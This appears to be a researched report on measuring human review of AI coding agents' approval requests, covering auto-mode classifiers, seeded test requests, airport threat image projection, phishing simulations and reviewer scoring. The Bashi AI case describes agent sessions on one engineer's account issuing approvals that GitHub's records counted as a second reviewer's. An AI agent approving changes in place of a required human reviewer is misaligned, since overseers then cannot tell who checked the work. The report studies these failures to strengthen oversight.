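Reversals are a skewed sample of mistakes, though. Someone has to notice a problem before reversing it, so the record leaves out the errors that careless users are most likely to overlook. The worst approvals may be missing too, because some harms, such as a leaked password file, can't be undone. People also reverse good changes when they change their minds. Denied actions never run, so the log can't show whether they would have done harm.

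Incident records are also selective. Anthropic reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, but it counted only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Suppose its systems flag 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 400 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have about 10 harmful sessions per 100,000 and manual approval about 6, even though auto mode has the lower percentage among flagged sessions. These flagging rates are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.

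### Users who no longer see prompts

By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to avoid prompts, and these rules were mostly very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command to a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

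Such departures can change a product's figures even if nobody reviews requests differently. Suppose 50 careful users deny 50% of bad requests and 50 hasty users deny 5%, so the average detection rate is 27.5%. If 40 of the hasty users switch their prompts off, the average among the remaining 60 users rises to 42.5%. The average could also fall, if experts write rules for commands they know to be safe and the remaining prompts go mostly to beginners.

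The switch to auto mode as the default in August 2026 makes the selection stronger. It doesn't override a default that a user or an administrator has already set, so most people on the affected plans who still approve every action by hand have deliberately chosen to. Comparing their approval rate with the rate from before August would therefore compare different groups of people.

In auto mode, a classifier also determines which actions a person sees. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, 20 of them bad, and the classifier refers 18 bad actions and 50 good ones to the user. Bad actions then make up 26% of the prompts, compared with 0.2% if the user reviewed every action, so users would probably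 deny a far larger share of prompts even if they read no more carefully. The two bad actions that the classifier missed never reach the user, so they don't lower the user's detection rate.

A company can track these changes by logging every action, whether or not it produced a prompt, along with the settings in force at the time. It can then report the share of actions a person had a chance to stop separately from how well people judged the actions they saw.

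### When an agent presses "approve"

A log of approvals may not even show that a person made them. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji, its technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through his own GitHub account. The company was preparing for a security audit and wanted GitHub's records to show that a second person had approved every change.

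From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked any merge into the main branch unless an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test had passed. All 263 merges up to 16 October, excluding automatic software updates, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, an agent had also worked on the change.

These 71 approvals were not necessarily rubber-stamps. Manji made some of the decisions himself and told a session to pass them on, and he left others to sessions he had told to review the code critically. He didn't record which were which. Saved transcripts show that a session issued each approval command, but not whether Manji had read the code.

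The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, which is better evidence of human review but not proof. One of the two engineers said review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. A metric that treats long comments as a sign of inspection would score these reviews highly, though an agent may have written them.

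Approval latency would be just as misleading here. Of the 88 approval commands that sessions issued through Manji's account, 57 ran a script that approved a change only if it had passed all its automated checks. Latency therefore depended partly on how long those checks took to run.

An approval record can omit the conditions a careful reviewer set. An engineer approved two changes on the condition that a particular fix would follow, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals. Manji's account merged both changes without the fix.

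The study covers one team of three, and Manji managed the two engineers he surveyed. It can't show how common such approvals are elsewhere. It does show that a team can have a complete set of approvals without knowing who made them. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Without that separation, a study of human review would have to exclude these approvals or find other evidence of who made them.

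### Running a seeded test on live work

Logs from a live product don't record whether users should have approved each request, so testers can add seeded actions, which are requests whose correct answer is known in advance. Suppose a company has 2,000 developers who use coding agents, and it wants to know how many would stop an upload of database passwords. The test must not endanger the developers' projects or deceive anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

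The company first asks developers for consent, telling them that they may occasionally see a false request, that approving one can't cause harm, and that they can opt out without penalty. It doesn't say when the tests will happen or what they will look like. This warning may make people more careful. Those who refuse may also differ from those who agree, so the company should report how many refused.

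At a random moment, the software holds back a real request and displays a false one in its place. The false request names harmless substitutes, such as an invented password file and an address that doesn't exist. It should resemble the agent's usual requests, but it shouldn't accuse a colleague of anything or ask for a real password.

Before it runs the first test, the company must guarantee that any false request a developer approves will be intercepted. The "approve" button on a false request should have no connection to the program that executes commands, and the invented file is a second safeguard if that separation fails. The software must also ignore a click on "don't ask again", because otherwise a developer who fell for the test would create a rule that permits real uploads.

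As soon as the developer answers, the software explains that the request was a test, that nothing ran, and why the right answer was to deny it. Developers who denied it also need this explanation, because they may otherwise report an attack or stop trusting an agent that did nothing wrong. The real request then appears as usual. Immediate disclosure is fair to developers, but the feedback gives them some training, which affects the results of later tests.

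The company also limits tests to, say, one per person a month, and doesn't test anyone who is dealing with an emergency. One round would produce up to 2,000 answers. With that many, a detection rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two prompt designs. A round gives very little information about any one developer, so managers should receive results for large groups only, and the company should delete the link between names and answers once it no longer needs it.

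### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have run a similar test, threat image projection, for decades. It inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the method's principles to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the technique's value as a measurement. The study covers 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. The officers knew about the system, which added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. When an officer pressed the alarm button, the system immediately showed whether the threat was false. If it was, the officer checked the bag again with the false threat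 removed.

The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good officers from weak ones. They split each officer's tests into two halves and measured how closely the scores on the two halves agreed. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and the rest from chance. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long should have reliability

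r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

This formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 false threats per officer, as long as the average officer caught fewer than 90% of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the person tested, and reaching that took an average of 214 false threats.

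By the same formula, a year of monthly tests would give a reliability of only about 0.22, so nearly four fifths of the variation between developers' scores would be chance. Developers may differ from one another more than trained officers do, in which case fewer tests would be enough. Testing at the airport's rate would be impractical, because a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would face about three simulated attacks daily.

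Officers' scores on the false images predicted how well they found real objects. The airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and imitation bombs, and officers found 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests. An officer whose score on the false images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding an item. But officers caught a larger share of the false images than of the real objects, so the score was better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

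One reason may be that some false images were easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 false images. The officers judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. Users could recognise a false approval request in the same way, for example if it appeared slightly late or used a command the agent never uses.

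Scores also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had got used to the same stored pictures. Higher scores made the test less useful for comparing officers, because most were now close to the maximum. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests instead of 93.

Officers also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid, so the airport's data had no usable false-alarm rate and the researchers couldn't calculate d′. Approval studies can avoid this problem by including legitimate counterparts to their seeds.

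### Simulated phishing

Companies test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and employees who click the link often get a short lesson immediately. Large trials suggest that these lessons teach people little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten such campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation, and concluded that the training had limited value. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, which covers a talk by two of the researchers, reports that training reduced phishing rates by only 1.7%.

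Employees who completed interactive lessons did better in later tests, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*. But people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees, found that lessons delivered after someone clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make people more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports a benefit from training, but attributes it to the periodic reminder that phishing exists rather than to the lessons, which employees rarely read because they lacked time or didn't expect them to be useful. If reminders also make users review approval requests more carefully, a live seeded test will temporarily improve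 the behaviour it measures.

The trials are more encouraging about measurement, because repeated tests can show whether some people are more likely to click than others, which a single test can't. In the healthcare trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once, more than a quarter at least twice and nearly 10% three times or more, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*. If everyone had received all ten emails and had the same chance of clicking each one, the 56% figure would imply that 18% clicked at least twice and 4% three times or more. Some employees therefore seem to have been much more likely to click than others.

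A repeat click may come from a lasting difference between people or from a habit that the first click strengthened. Only employees who click receive training, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained employees would make even useful training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) corrects for both problems statistically and still finds that clicking was more persistent among employees who engaged with the training than among those who dismissed it. The researchers suggest that a test without consequences may embolden people. A company that tests approvals could avoid much of this uncertainty by telling everyone when a request was false but choosing at random who gets further training.

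Colleagues may also warn each other about the tests. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) divided employees into 30 random groups to make this less likely, varied the timing, never sent anyone the same email twice, and tested each person at most ten times in a year. Developers on one team could easily share a screenshot of a false request, so a company should rotate these requests and record when each person first saw one.

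Frequent testing can also make people anxious or resentful. An Inside Higher Ed review of Shawna Malvini Redden's book *101 Pat-Downs* quotes her observation that regular tests of airport officers can cause "some on-the-job paranoia", though this doesn't show how common the reaction is. A company can learn how its own staff react by tracking opt-outs and complaints, and by using an anonymous survey to ask whether they consider the tests fair.

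### Randomised changes to the prompts

A company can also test a change without planting test requests, by showing a new approval prompt to a random half of its users. Randomization prevents self-selection at the start, but the company still doesn't know which requests users should have denied. Suppose 2% of requests are bad and the new wording reduces denials from 3% of requests to 2%. The company can't tell from this drop whether users are refusing fewer harmless requests or catching fewer bad ones.

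| What changed | Bad requests denied | Good requests denied | All requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording, first possibility | 50% | 2.0% | 3% |
| New wording, fewer needless denials | 50% | 1.0% | 2% |
| Old wording, second possibility | 75% | 1.5% | 3% |
| New wording, more missed bad requests | 25% | 1.5% | 2% |

Changing how often users are prompted is harder to interpret, because it also changes which requests they see. Suppose a user sees 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, and denies 15 of the bad ones and 15 of the good ones. If the software stops asking about 800 of the good requests, her denials will fall from 30 to about 18 and her denial rate will rise from 3% to 9%, even though she reviews requests as carefully as before.

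Frequent prompts may also lead people to turn them off. Suppose 1,000 users get frequent prompts and 400 turn them off, while another 1,000 get fewer prompts and 100 turn them off. Among those who keep their prompts, 20% of the first group and 16% of the second deny a seeded action. The first group has the higher denial rate, but only 120 of its original 1,000 users stopped the action, compared with 144 in the second. The company should compare everyone it assigned to each version, including people who no longer see prompts. It should also keep each user on one version throughout the test to avoid the bias that Wang and Baiocchi describe.

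### When the results count against someone

Banks may soon have a reason to score their reviewers, because Hsu and colleagues propose classifying financial agents into five levels of autonomy based partly on how people review them. At one level, a person approves every important action. For example, an agent might prepare a loan application but pause for approval before each change to the bank's records. If its reviewers approved by reflex, the agent would move to the next level, which is for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when they are uncertain.

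The evidence would include approval latency, the catch rate for intercepted wrong proposals, edit and rejection rates, and a sample of reviews that the bank checks for quality. In the loan example, a planted proposal might enter the wrong income for an applicant. Hsu and colleagues argue that even an independent assessor would need the bank's own approval logs, because a test in a shared environment can't measure how these reviewers behave at work.

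A proposal like this gives banks and their staff a reason to improve the numbers. Besides padding their response times, reviewers can make trivial edits, or reject a proposal once and approve it when it returns. They can also look for signs of a test instead of looking for mistakes. Airport officers have a similar incentive, since EU rules require additional training for those who score below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise officers based on their results.

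If reviewers are scored only on the bad requests they catch, the easiest way to score well is to deny more. Suppose a reviewer has the d′ of 1.26 found for the short description in the four-interface study. With a criterion of 0.75, she denies 45% of bad requests and 8% of good ones. If she lowers her criterion to −0.5, she denies 87% of bad requests but also 45% of good ones. If 2% of requests are bad, she would then block about 440 legitimate actions in every 1,000 requests. Scoring false denials as well as catches removes most of the reward for denying more.

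*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests some measurable signs of meaningful human review. It tells organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI's decision, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. As an option, it suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information, which it calls "mystery shopping". It sets no minimum number of overrides, a target that reviewers could easily meet with needless denials.

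Caseload helps show whether a low score is the reviewer's failure or the organisation's. A reviewer who misses most test proposals may be careless, or may have 300 requests to answer in a morning. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that people who supervise agents can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They argue that organisations should assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. Before disciplining the reviewer with 300 requests, a bank could cut her queue to 50 and repeat the tests.
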